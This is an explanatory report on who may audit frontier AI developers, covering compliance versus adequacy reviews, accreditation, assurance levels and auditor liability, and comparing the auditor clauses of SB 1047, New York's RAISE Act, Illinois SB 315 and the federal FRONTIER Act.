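# Who may audit frontier AI developers: qualification, accreditation and liability

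## What auditors of AI developers do, and what qualification, accreditation and liability mean

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Laws that single out these companies usually define them by the computing power they use in training, sometimes together with their revenue. Many of these companies have published a frontier AI framework, a set of written rules for assessing and reducing the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a very large cyberattack or a loss of human control over an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of companies with a framework at twelve as of May 2025.

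Outsiders such as customers, governments and rival developers have little way of knowing whether a company keeps to its framework. The people who carry it out know far more, often more than the company's own board. An auditor is an outside party that examines the developer against stated requirements and reports a conclusion. It can be an accounting firm or a specialist organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Laws, codes of practice and voluntary agreements increasingly call for such audits, and the White House said in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. It is much less clear who is fit to audit, who could vouch for them, and what they would owe to anyone who relied on a careless conclusion.

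### What a governance audit examines

A governance audit examines the company rather than any one model. The auditor may check whether the company follows its frontier AI framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether its mitigations are adequate to the risk. An auditor can do one of these checks without the others, so readers of the audit report need to know which one was done.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company does what its framework promises. In an adequacy review, the outsider judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company whose framework promises too little can still pass a compliance review.

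Even compliance takes some work to check, because many commitments are vague. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, included the line that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, which is a commitment that no conduct could breach. One way round the problem is to translate the framework into controls, meaning policies, processes or technical measures that change the level of risk. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example. Suppose that a company has promised to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model (a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). The company might support that promise with five controls:

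- two staff members act as monitors of the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- a team reviews the threat model every quarter;
- staff hold a check-in meeting after each release.

The auditor then tests a random sample of the controls for each objective, marks each one "yes" or "no", and notes any deviations. Anyone who has audited a bank or a cloud provider will recognize this method. Alternatively, an auditor could grade the framework's commitments as written, which is cheaper but leaves a lot to interpretation, or rate the maturity of the company's processes on a five-step scale.

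An auditor needs different evidence to establish that a control exists than to establish that it works. An organisation chart or board minutes can show who is responsible for a quarterly review, and approval emails and internal reports can show that the review took place. To find out whether anybody took it seriously, the auditor probably has to interview staff or follow the process from start to finish. For technical safeguards, the auditor may need system logs or its own tests. Better evidence supports a more confident conclusion, but collecting it gives the auditor access to more of the developer's secrets.

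Adequacy is the hardest of the three. All five controls in the example could earn a "yes" even if the safety case was wrong. To judge the safety case, an auditor has to assess, for example, how much a model would help someone trying to build a weapon and whether the safeguards would stop a determined and skilled attacker. Experts disagree about such questions, but accountants may give an opinion only against suitable criteria, which are benchmarks precise and neutral enough that competent practitioners would reach similar conclusions.

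### How this differs from testing a model

A tester gives a model tasks and measures what it does. The tester may check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether clever prompting can get it to answer questions it should refuse. The result is a finding about that model in the configuration tested.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. The paper is about a company's internal auditors, but the comparison also applies to external ones. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they require scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date quickly as attackers find new prompts and developers change the model. Even a model that behaves well can have its weights, the learned numbers that make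 it up, stolen. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, where conventional IT and security auditors already have most of the skills. Governance audits cover who may approve a release, who can stop one, and how employees can raise concerns with the board. These arrangements change slowly, so the findings stay current for longer.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a correct finding about one model can still mislead people about the company. For example, a developer might pass every test on its public model while its own staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. A governance auditor will often want test results as evidence and may rerun some of the tests, but the tests alone cannot show whether management acted on the results.

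So far, developers have mostly bought tests. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found outside evaluations of particular capabilities and information security certificates, but little evidence that outsiders were checking governance as a whole or compliance with frameworks. The companies' written commitments showed a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 50% for external audit because its framework requires third parties to validate security controls and stress-test safeguards, though OpenAI did not commit to an audit of whether it follows the framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, were exceptions and had committed by May 2025 to commissioning compliance reviews.

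The word "audit" does little to distinguish these activities. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published approaches to auditing AI systems built from several components, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. Most of the actors who did appear were neither external nor independent, and about two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concluded that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

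### Qualification, licence, accreditation and certification

People who argue about who should audit AI developers use four terms that are easy to mix up.

A qualification shows that an individual has the knowledge and skill for a job, as an accountant's professional examinations do. ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for bodies that assess individuals in this way. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), calls them personnel certification bodies, which is one source of confusion over the terms.

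A licence is a government's permission for a firm to do the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for governments to license private bodies to verify that AI developers comply with the rules. Such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

Accreditation is also given to a firm, but it is a judgement about ability rather than a permission. An authoritative body examines the firm and formally recognises that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. A government could require accreditation for a licence, or license firms on some other basis.

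Certification is a written assurance from an independent body that the audited company's product, service or system meets specific requirements. The Swiss government's *Accreditation and certification* (kmu.admin.ch) distinguishes certification, which confirms compliance, from accreditation, which recognises competence.

A developer can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body audits the developer and issues a certificate if the developer meets the requirements. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is fit to audit management systems, normally against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recommends in *How to become a certification body*. ISO wrote both standards but takes no part in accreditation or certification, and it does not let anyone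 use its logo in connection with certification. The Global Accreditation Cooperation coordinates accreditation across borders, having replaced the two organisations that used to do so.

Accreditation is not compulsory, so a developer can hold a certificate from a body that nobody has accredited. ISO notes that such a body is not necessarily disreputable, but nobody has independently confirmed its competence. Even when the certifying body is accredited and competent, its certificate can cover very little of what worries people about frontier AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether management processes exist. The standard does not require the staff involved to understand the systems.

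Competent auditing requires both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues rate six types of firm as possible reviewers. They rate the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) low on AI expertise and high on compliance experience, and AI evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise and low on compliance experience. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. They suggest combining firms in a joint team, though this makes it less clear who is responsible for the result.

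### How much an auditor's report promises

Accountants have an established vocabulary for how much a reader may rely on a report. Most countries' versions draw on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information. Under it, an accountant can carry out an attestation engagement, in which the developer makes a claim, such as that it followed its frontier AI framework last year, and the accountant reports on whether that claim is right.

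Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. The IAASB's model wording, adapted to a developer, would be "In our opinion, the developer has complied, in all material respects, with its frontier AI framework." The phrase "in all material respects" allows for lapses too small to matter to the report's users.

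Limited assurance involves fewer checks than reasonable assurance and leaves a greater risk of error. The auditor words the conclusion as a double negative: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer has not complied with its framework." This conclusion depends much more on how hard the auditor looked than the positive one given under reasonable assurance, though a casual reader may think they mean the same thing. The IAASB therefore expects a fuller account of the work behind it.

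Agreed-upon procedures provide no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports only the facts. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner gives no opinion or conclusion. A finding might read, "We requested minutes of the four quarterly threat-model reviews for 2026 and received minutes for three," and the reader has to decide whether the missing set matters.

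*New possibilities when performing attestation services* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022) illustrates the choice with an imaginary day-care centre. The centre advertises that it exceeds the legal requirements, with three carers for every eight small children where the rules require two for every ten. Parents and regulators want this confirmed. To get an opinion with reasonable assurance (an "examination" in American usage) or a conclusion with limited assurance (a "review"), the centre must first make a formal claim about its own compliance and have a reasonable basis for it. It has no such basis, so it has to settle for agreed-upon procedures. A developer with no process of its own for checking whether it follows its framework could end up in the same position, even if an accountant were willing to do more. The American rules may change, since the profession's standard-setters published draft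 revisions in February and March 2026, according to *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

Accountants who lack AI expertise can bring in outside specialists, but under ISAE 3000 the practitioner who signs is solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its requirements on the use of external experts, and the changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

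### How a negligent opinion could lead to a claim

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer followed its framework. In fact, the developer skipped a test for dangerous biological capabilities before a release, and the auditor never opened the log that would have shown it. Months later, a user causes serious harm with the model's help.

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show more than that the auditor's opinion was wrong. According to *Liability and Risk Management*, from Super Lawyers, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others), that the defendant breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury in a reasonably foreseeable way. Here, the breach would be failing to open a log that a careful auditor would have opened. Causation could be difficult to show in the AI case, because the auditor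 can argue that the developer would have released the model anyway, or that the user would have found help elsewhere.

Three groups might sue:

- **The client.** The developer hired the auditor and has a contract with it. If a careful audit would have uncovered the skipped test in time, the developer can say that it paid for a warning and did not get one.
- **Investors.** People who bought shares in the developer, or lent it money, may have trusted the report. They usually have no contract with the auditor, and their loss is purely financial.
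- **People injured by a model.** They have no contract either, and most of them will never have heard of the audit.

The position of injured people is the least certain. A company has a general duty to take reasonable care not to physically harm other people or damage their property, and it owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Lawfare applies this duty to frontier developers. But an auditor does not build or release the model, so a court would have to decide whether a careless report is enough to create a duty to strangers. The decision would probably depend a good deal on what the auditor had agreed to check and for whose benefit.

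An auditor can state that a report is only for named users. Under the IAASB's standard ISAE 3000, the absence of such a restriction does not by itself mean that the auditor owes a legal duty to other readers. Whether the auditor does depends on the circumstances of each case and local law.

Competence rules affect liability because a court deciding whether an auditor was careless needs some idea of what a careful auditor does. In an established profession, much of that idea comes from the profession's own rules. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, notes that a defendant may offer compliance with professional standards as evidence of reasonable conduct. If a law demands only a "qualified" or "independent" auditor, an injured person will struggle to prove that the auditor fell short, and a conscientious auditor will have just as much trouble proving that it did enough.

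Uncertainty about liability affects who takes the work. Auditors normally carry professional indemnity insurance (called errors and omissions insurance in the US), which covers negligence claims. An insurer that cannot tell what counts as negligence, or how large a claim might be, may charge high premiums or exclude the work. A large accounting firm with a great deal to lose then has reason to decline the engagement, or to offer agreed-upon procedures instead of an opinion. A small specialist may accept the engagement, but if it makes a serious mistake without adequate insurance, it may be unable to pay people with valid claims against it.

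## Auditor qualifications in US state bills and laws

US states have so far enacted very little law on who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. California's legislature passed a bill with an audit requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislators removed a similar clause from a draft. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and audits under it begin in 2028. No regulator or court has yet applied any of these clauses, so they can be interpreted only from their wording, some of which could mean quite different things.

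### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have applied mainly to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 1 January 2026, each of these developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

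The audit clause set few requirements for the auditor. The developer had to retain one "that conducts audits consistent with best practices for auditors", and the audit had to be "independent", which the bill did not define. The clause did not require the auditor to have any knowledge of AI or prohibit it from owning shares in the developer.

The legislature left the detail to the Government Operations Agency, whose regulations auditors would have had to follow. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve those regulations before they took effect. The bill reserved seats on the board for people from the open-source community and the AI industry, for academics, and for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. It reserved none for auditing experts, though the Senate Rules Committee could have chosen them for its two unrestricted appointments. The first regulations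 were due by 1 January 2027, a year after audits were to begin, so unless the agency issued them early, the first auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody knows how demanding the regulations would have been.

The audit itself would have been hard because the auditor had to report on compliance with a whole section of the bill, including a duty to take reasonable care to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks of mass casualties and other critical harms. Checking that duty would have required an adequacy review as well as a compliance review.

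The bill would, however, have made the auditor's job easier in one respect than the later Illinois law does. It required the developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise that the company "may also solicit" outside advice would probably have failed that test, and the auditor could have reported the failure.

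SB 1047 also included penalties for auditors. Under paragraph (7) of the audit clause, an auditor could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report. The penalty provision is confusing, apparently because of a numbering mistake. It allowed the state's Attorney General to seek a civil penalty from an auditor in two situations:

- the auditor violated paragraph (6), whatever the auditor's state of mind;
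- the auditor violated any other paragraph of the audit clause, or the agency's regulations, intentionally or with reckless disregard.

Paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the report and give the Attorney General access to it, so an auditor cannot violate it. The drafters probably meant paragraph (7). The mistake would have made little difference to a dishonest auditor, because a knowing misrepresentation is intentional and falls under the second heading anyway.

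The bill's penalty amounts were also unclear. It capped penalties at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for any subsequent violation and $10 million in total for related violations, but the $50,000 cap applied only to the section on computing clusters, which did not concern auditors. A court would therefore have had to work out the cap for an auditor's first violation. By contrast, a developer whose first violation caused death or property damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

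These penalties would not have applied to an auditor who was merely careless. But the Attorney General could also have sued for damages or an injunction over any violation of the chapter, which might have included carelessly departing from the agency's regulations. The bill left other law in place, so a client or an injured person could still have tried an ordinary negligence claim.

### New York's RAISE Act and the drafts of 2025

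*AI Audits*, a memo written around September 2025, compares two of the "prints" (successive versions) of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Print A6453-A, like SB 1047, required an annual third-party audit, a review of the developer's internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor. The next print, A6453-B, had no audit requirement. It would instead require developers to publish their safety protocols, review them every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep testing logs detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

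*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a slightly different account, in which New York "initially passed" an audit requirement that was then dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The memo is more specific about the timing. It describes the print without the audit clause as the current text three months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, so the clause was removed well before she signed, whoever pressed for its removal.

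Lawmakers later amended the Act to bring it close to California's newer law. The remaining duty requires large developers to describe, in their frontier AI frameworks, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client note, calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. A developer could presumably satisfy this duty by describing very little use of third parties.

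A New York State Senate bill, S10373, would add an annual check by a "third party verifier". It defines the verifier as anyone the developer engages to verify compliance with its framework, except an affiliate of the developer. On that definition alone, a developer could engage almost anybody outside its corporate group.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers only to describe their use of third parties. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030 by auditors with specified qualifications, but legislators deleted that requirement on 2 September 2025.

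Two other bills from 2025 show that legislators had more precise wording available. Michigan's HB 4668 would have required the auditor to employ or contract experts in corporate compliance and technical experts in the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Illinois's HB 3506 would have required only a "reputable" auditor. According to *AI Audits*, both bills would also have required the auditor to point out any part of the developer's protocol that was too unclear to check. This requirement is useful because so many frameworks contain vague commitments, but the Illinois law of 2026 does not expressly include it.

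### Illinois SB 315: how the clause changed

SB 315 became the first American law to require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. It applies to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

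The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed by Senator Mary Edly-Allen on 11 May, contained the first version of the audit clause, which lasted about a week. It required the developer to hire a third party for an "independent audit" and the third party to work "consistent with best practices". It set no other conditions on who could do the audit. Two days after the filing, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said in committee that he saw nothing that would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". He was more or less right, because the neighbour would have had to follow unspecified best practices but would not have needed any auditing experience.

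On 19 May, Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) with a much longer auditor clause. Capitol News Illinois reported that the week's amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic is one of the companies that the law would cover, but the outlet did not attribute the auditor clause to anyone in particular.

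The new clause went into the final law unchanged. A last-minute *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) changed only the definition of a frontier developer. According to LegiScan's tracking page *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Curran became a chief co-sponsor the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

The table compares the clause with its two predecessors.

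| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 315, first amendment | SB 315, final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| How to audit | Best practices for auditors, plus state regulations | Best practices | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Competence | Nothing in the audit clause | Nothing | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
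| Financial ties | Nothing in the audit clause | Nothing | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other |
| Fees | Nothing in the audit clause | Nothing | Payment may not depend on the results |
| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | Any identified noncompliance | "Material deviations", with an explanation |

The last row shows a relaxed reporting requirement. Under the bill's first amendment, the auditor had to report every failure it identified. Under the final law, the auditor describes whether the developer "substantially complied" and which deviations were material, so it has to decide which lapses are too small to mention. Accountants routinely make such decisions, but an organisation whose experience is in testing models may never have made one.

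### What the final wording requires

The final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains two tests of an auditor's fitness, and both are less clear than they look.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not define the phrase. American accountants use it for their profession's standards for auditing financial statements. The legislature may have meant those standards, or whatever standards become generally accepted for audits of AI developers.

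The other is "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which must include "experience employing or contracting with" specialists in frontier model safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the clause as requiring the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the clause requires only experience of employing or hiring people who have it. The Act sets no minimum number of experts or years, and it does not expressly require any of those people to work on the audit in question. A court might well decide that an auditor needs experts on the team to be competent to audit a frontier developer, but it would be interpreting the general phrase "demonstrated competence".

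The ban on financial interests has no minimum, so read literally, it would stop a firm that owned a single share in the developer from auditing it. But the Act does not define "financial interest", and it does not mention a firm that earns large consulting fees from the developer or one that helped write the framework it is auditing. Nor does the ban expressly cover shares owned by the firm's staff. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit's personnel and the firm's procedures for managing them. The developer may redact the published version for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

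The fee rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from choosing an auditor with a reputation for leniency or hiring a different one the following year if it disliked the result.

### Who checks the auditor

The Act does not set up an accreditation scheme for auditors. No state body approves auditors before they start work, and the emergency management agency, which administers the Act, has no power under it to set their qualifications. The agency keeps a public list of large frontier developers, which must file annual disclosure statements and pay fees, but the Act does not provide for a similar list of auditors.

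The Act does not penalise auditors either. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to large frontier developers. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements also applies only to developers. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, but would not face a civil penalty under the Act for knowingly signing something false. SB 1047 would have exposed the auditor to one. General law on fraud and negligence still applies, because the Act leaves duties under other laws in place. The Act does not give private individuals a right to sue over violations of it.

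This leaves the developer as the main enforcer of the competence clause. A developer can face a penalty if it fails to have a third party perform an audit "as required", and the Attorney General could argue that an audit by an incompetent firm does not count. The developer could answer that it hired an outsider, received a report and published it. It is unclear which argument would win, and the question would usually come up only after the audit was finished. The Attorney General could use the report as evidence, since it must list the people involved, the methods they used and the information they reviewed. For a company with revenue just over the threshold, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the risk to its reputation may matter more.

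A separate California bill, AB 1405, would take a more direct approach. Under the version described in a California Legislature analysis, auditors would enrol with the state and list any accreditations they held and who granted them. They would also describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they followed industry best practices. The bill would ban knowing misrepresentations in audit reports, and a California State Assembly committee proposed tighter limits on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Enrolment would make auditors easier to compare, but an auditor with no accreditations could apparently still enrol. The bill defines a covered audit as one that a state statute requires. SB 53 requires none, so an audit of a frontier developer's framework would not currently qualify.

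Illinois's agency can also designate a federal regime as a substitute for the state's if, among other conditions, the federal regime includes independent audits with requirements at least as strict. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar competence clause.

### The objection that no certified auditors exist

The industry groups still objected after the second amendment. In committee on 20 May, a representative of TechNet, a technology trade association, said Illinois would be requiring private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. NetChoice, another trade association, told a House committee on 26 May that nobody certifies or licenses auditors of frontier AI, that nobody has written the standards the bill refers to, and that the bill contained no process for creating them (*Testimony in Opposition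 to Illinois SB 315*, 2026). It said developers would face an impossible choice between hiring auditors who do not exist and paying penalties of up to $3 million. It asked the committee to delete the audit requirement or, failing that, to commission a study of whether audits were feasible and wait for the results.

Parts of the testimony are wrong about the bill. NetChoice criticised a definition of child safety risk and a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but the Act contains neither. The $3 million figure applies to repeat violations. The Act requires auditors to be competent, not certified, and an organisation can show competence through its record even where no certification exists.

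NetChoice's central point is harder to dismiss. If there are no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI safety, neither the developer nor the auditor can be sure in advance that an audit will comply with the Act. A developer could hire the best available firm in good faith and still face an argument that the firm used the wrong method.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, calls the objection weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and because a legal requirement will encourage expertise and standards to develop. The second argument is plausible, since few firms will invest in learning to do audits that nobody has to buy. But it is a prediction, and the centre also thinks that auditors still need to improve their methods and that the Illinois agency should publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.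 This partly concedes NetChoice's point that standards are missing, though the centre treats that as a reason to write standards rather than drop the audits.

The centre also argues that the audit is modest, because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. This describes most of the work, but the Act also has the auditor report on compliance with the whole section that contains the audit clause, and that section forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a developer announced that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, the auditor would need somebody who understands the evidence on biological weapons to judge whether that statement was misleading, or at least reasonable and made in good faith.

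OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to need an auditor, both testified in favour of the bill. Their support suggests that they did not consider the requirement impossible, though it does not prove that enough qualified auditors will exist by 2028.

### Three possible auditors

To see how the wording applies, suppose a developer is choosing an auditor for 2028 and has offers from an accounting firm, a small nonprofit that evaluates models, and a general management consultancy.

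The accounting firm hired five AI safety researchers in 2027. It has the best claim to know generally accepted auditing standards, in either sense of the phrase, and it has audited internal controls for decades. A year of employing the researchers probably counts as "experience employing", since the Act sets no minimum. The firm's case on this requirement would be much weaker if it had hired them the week before the audit. Its main problem may be financial ties to the developer. It must make sure it holds no investment in the developer, and it will want legal advice on whether selling the developer tax or consulting services amounts to a financial interest.

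The nonprofit has fifteen staff, most of whom test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It passes the expertise test more easily than the accounting firm does. However, the Act requires competence "to perform the audit", which covers compliance and internal controls. A good record of testing models' capabilities does not obviously show that the nonprofit can tell whether a company's quarterly risk reviews took place. If "generally accepted auditing standards" means the accountants' standards, the nonprofit probably has to bring in people trained in them. A donation from the developer, or free use of the developer's computing power, might also be a financial interest, so a cautious nonprofit would refuse both.

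The consultancy advises companies on regulatory compliance, and last year it helped this developer draft its framework. It has no AI safety staff but plans to subcontract a well-known researcher. It probably does not qualify yet, because planning to hire an expert does not count as experience of hiring one. After one such contract on another project, it could argue that it had the experience, and the clause does not clearly rule that out. Its earlier work on the framework is a more serious concern, because it would be checking compliance with commitments it helped write. The ban on financial interests does not obviously cover this. A court might hold that such an audit is not "independent", or it might accept that disclosing the conflict in the report was enough.

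Latham & Watkins expect the wording to limit the choice of auditors considerably at first, for much the same reasons. They suggest that developers also consider firms with experience in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, and assess whether those firms could acquire the AI expertise by 2028. The Act also lets an auditor contract with experts instead of employing them, so the accounting firm could take the engagement and subcontract the nonprofit's researchers. That combination fits the Illinois wording better than any of the three candidates alone, provided the accounting firm is willing to sign the report.

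## Federal licensing proposals, state pilots and the White House accord

Illinois lets each developer choose its own auditor without prior government approval. A bill in Congress would limit the largest developers to auditing organisations licensed by a federal official. Connecticut has a pilot based on the same idea, and California considered a version of it. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, but the accord does not define who qualifies as one.

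### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. The bill was still in committee in September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

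OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the requirement for outside assessment. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate.

The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only the bigger developers would need an auditor. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years and together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The Illinois law uses only a revenue threshold, set at $500 million in a single year. The federal bill would therefore cover some companies that the Illinois law doesn't, such as a developer that has spent billions on training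 but sold very little.

Large developers would hire a compliance auditor, who would not need a licence. Very large developers would also hire an IVO, which would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What it assesses | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate |
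| Who decides whether it is fit | The developer, at least at first | The Under Secretary |
| How often it reports | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the full report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client |

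(A company that grows past a threshold later would get 90 days.)

The clause on compliance auditors is nearly the same as the one in Illinois. It has the same test of "demonstrated competence" and the same rules on financial interests and fees, so it shares the weaknesses of the Illinois wording.

The federal bill does change one phrase, replacing Illinois's requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards" with a reference to generally accepted "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". An organisation that tests models would have less reason to worry that the bill holds it to the accounting profession's standards, but the new phrase is just as undefined as the old one.

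The compliance auditor's task is also narrower than in Illinois, because it covers only the developer's framework, not the rest of the section. But the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so it might be harder for a developer to fill its framework with promises that are impossible to break.

### What an IVO would have to judge

An IVO would carry out an adequacy review against the bill's benchmark of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack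 without meaningful human oversight.

This benchmark is difficult to apply. Suppose that a model speeds up vaccine research but also gives a skilled attacker slightly more help in making a pathogen. To decide whether the developer's mitigations are acceptable, the IVO has to estimate the value of the vaccines and the probability of an attack. Testing the model would help estimate the probability but would reveal little about the vaccines' value, and accountants have no established method for estimating either. An IVO would probably need people who can estimate a technology's benefits to society, and even then two competent IVOs could easily reach different answers.

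The bill partly addresses NetChoice's objection that the Illinois law would require developers to hire auditors who do not exist. Very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client. If no applicant were good enough, the duty would never start. But a single licence could start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if the new IVO had the staff for only one of them. The duty to hire a compliance auditor would begin a year after enactment, whether or not suitable auditors were available.

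### Getting a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. The bill sets out much of what they must contain, starting with a plan that each applicant has to file. The plan must cover:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods that the applicant will use to assess developers;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it;
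- how it will keep its methods up to date as models change;
- which subcontractors it intends to use;
- the technical qualifications of the staff and subcontractors who will do the assessments.

The bill requires applicants to disclose their staff's qualifications but sets no minimum, such as a particular degree, a professional examination or a set number of years in the field. However, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of the plan is adequate before granting a licence. Staffing is one of those elements, so the Under Secretary could reject an applicant whose staff were not qualified enough. The Under Secretary's office would have to set that standard, either in the regulations or case by case.

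The finding is demanding because the plan must be adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. But the IVO can only recommend changes, and the bill does not expressly oblige the developer to make them. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do in response, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO believes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

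Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

An applicant must also have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This requirement is broader than the ban on financial interests for compliance auditors. The Illinois law does not make clear whether consulting fees, donated computing power or help writing a framework would disqualify an auditor. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could ask about all these ties before granting a licence.

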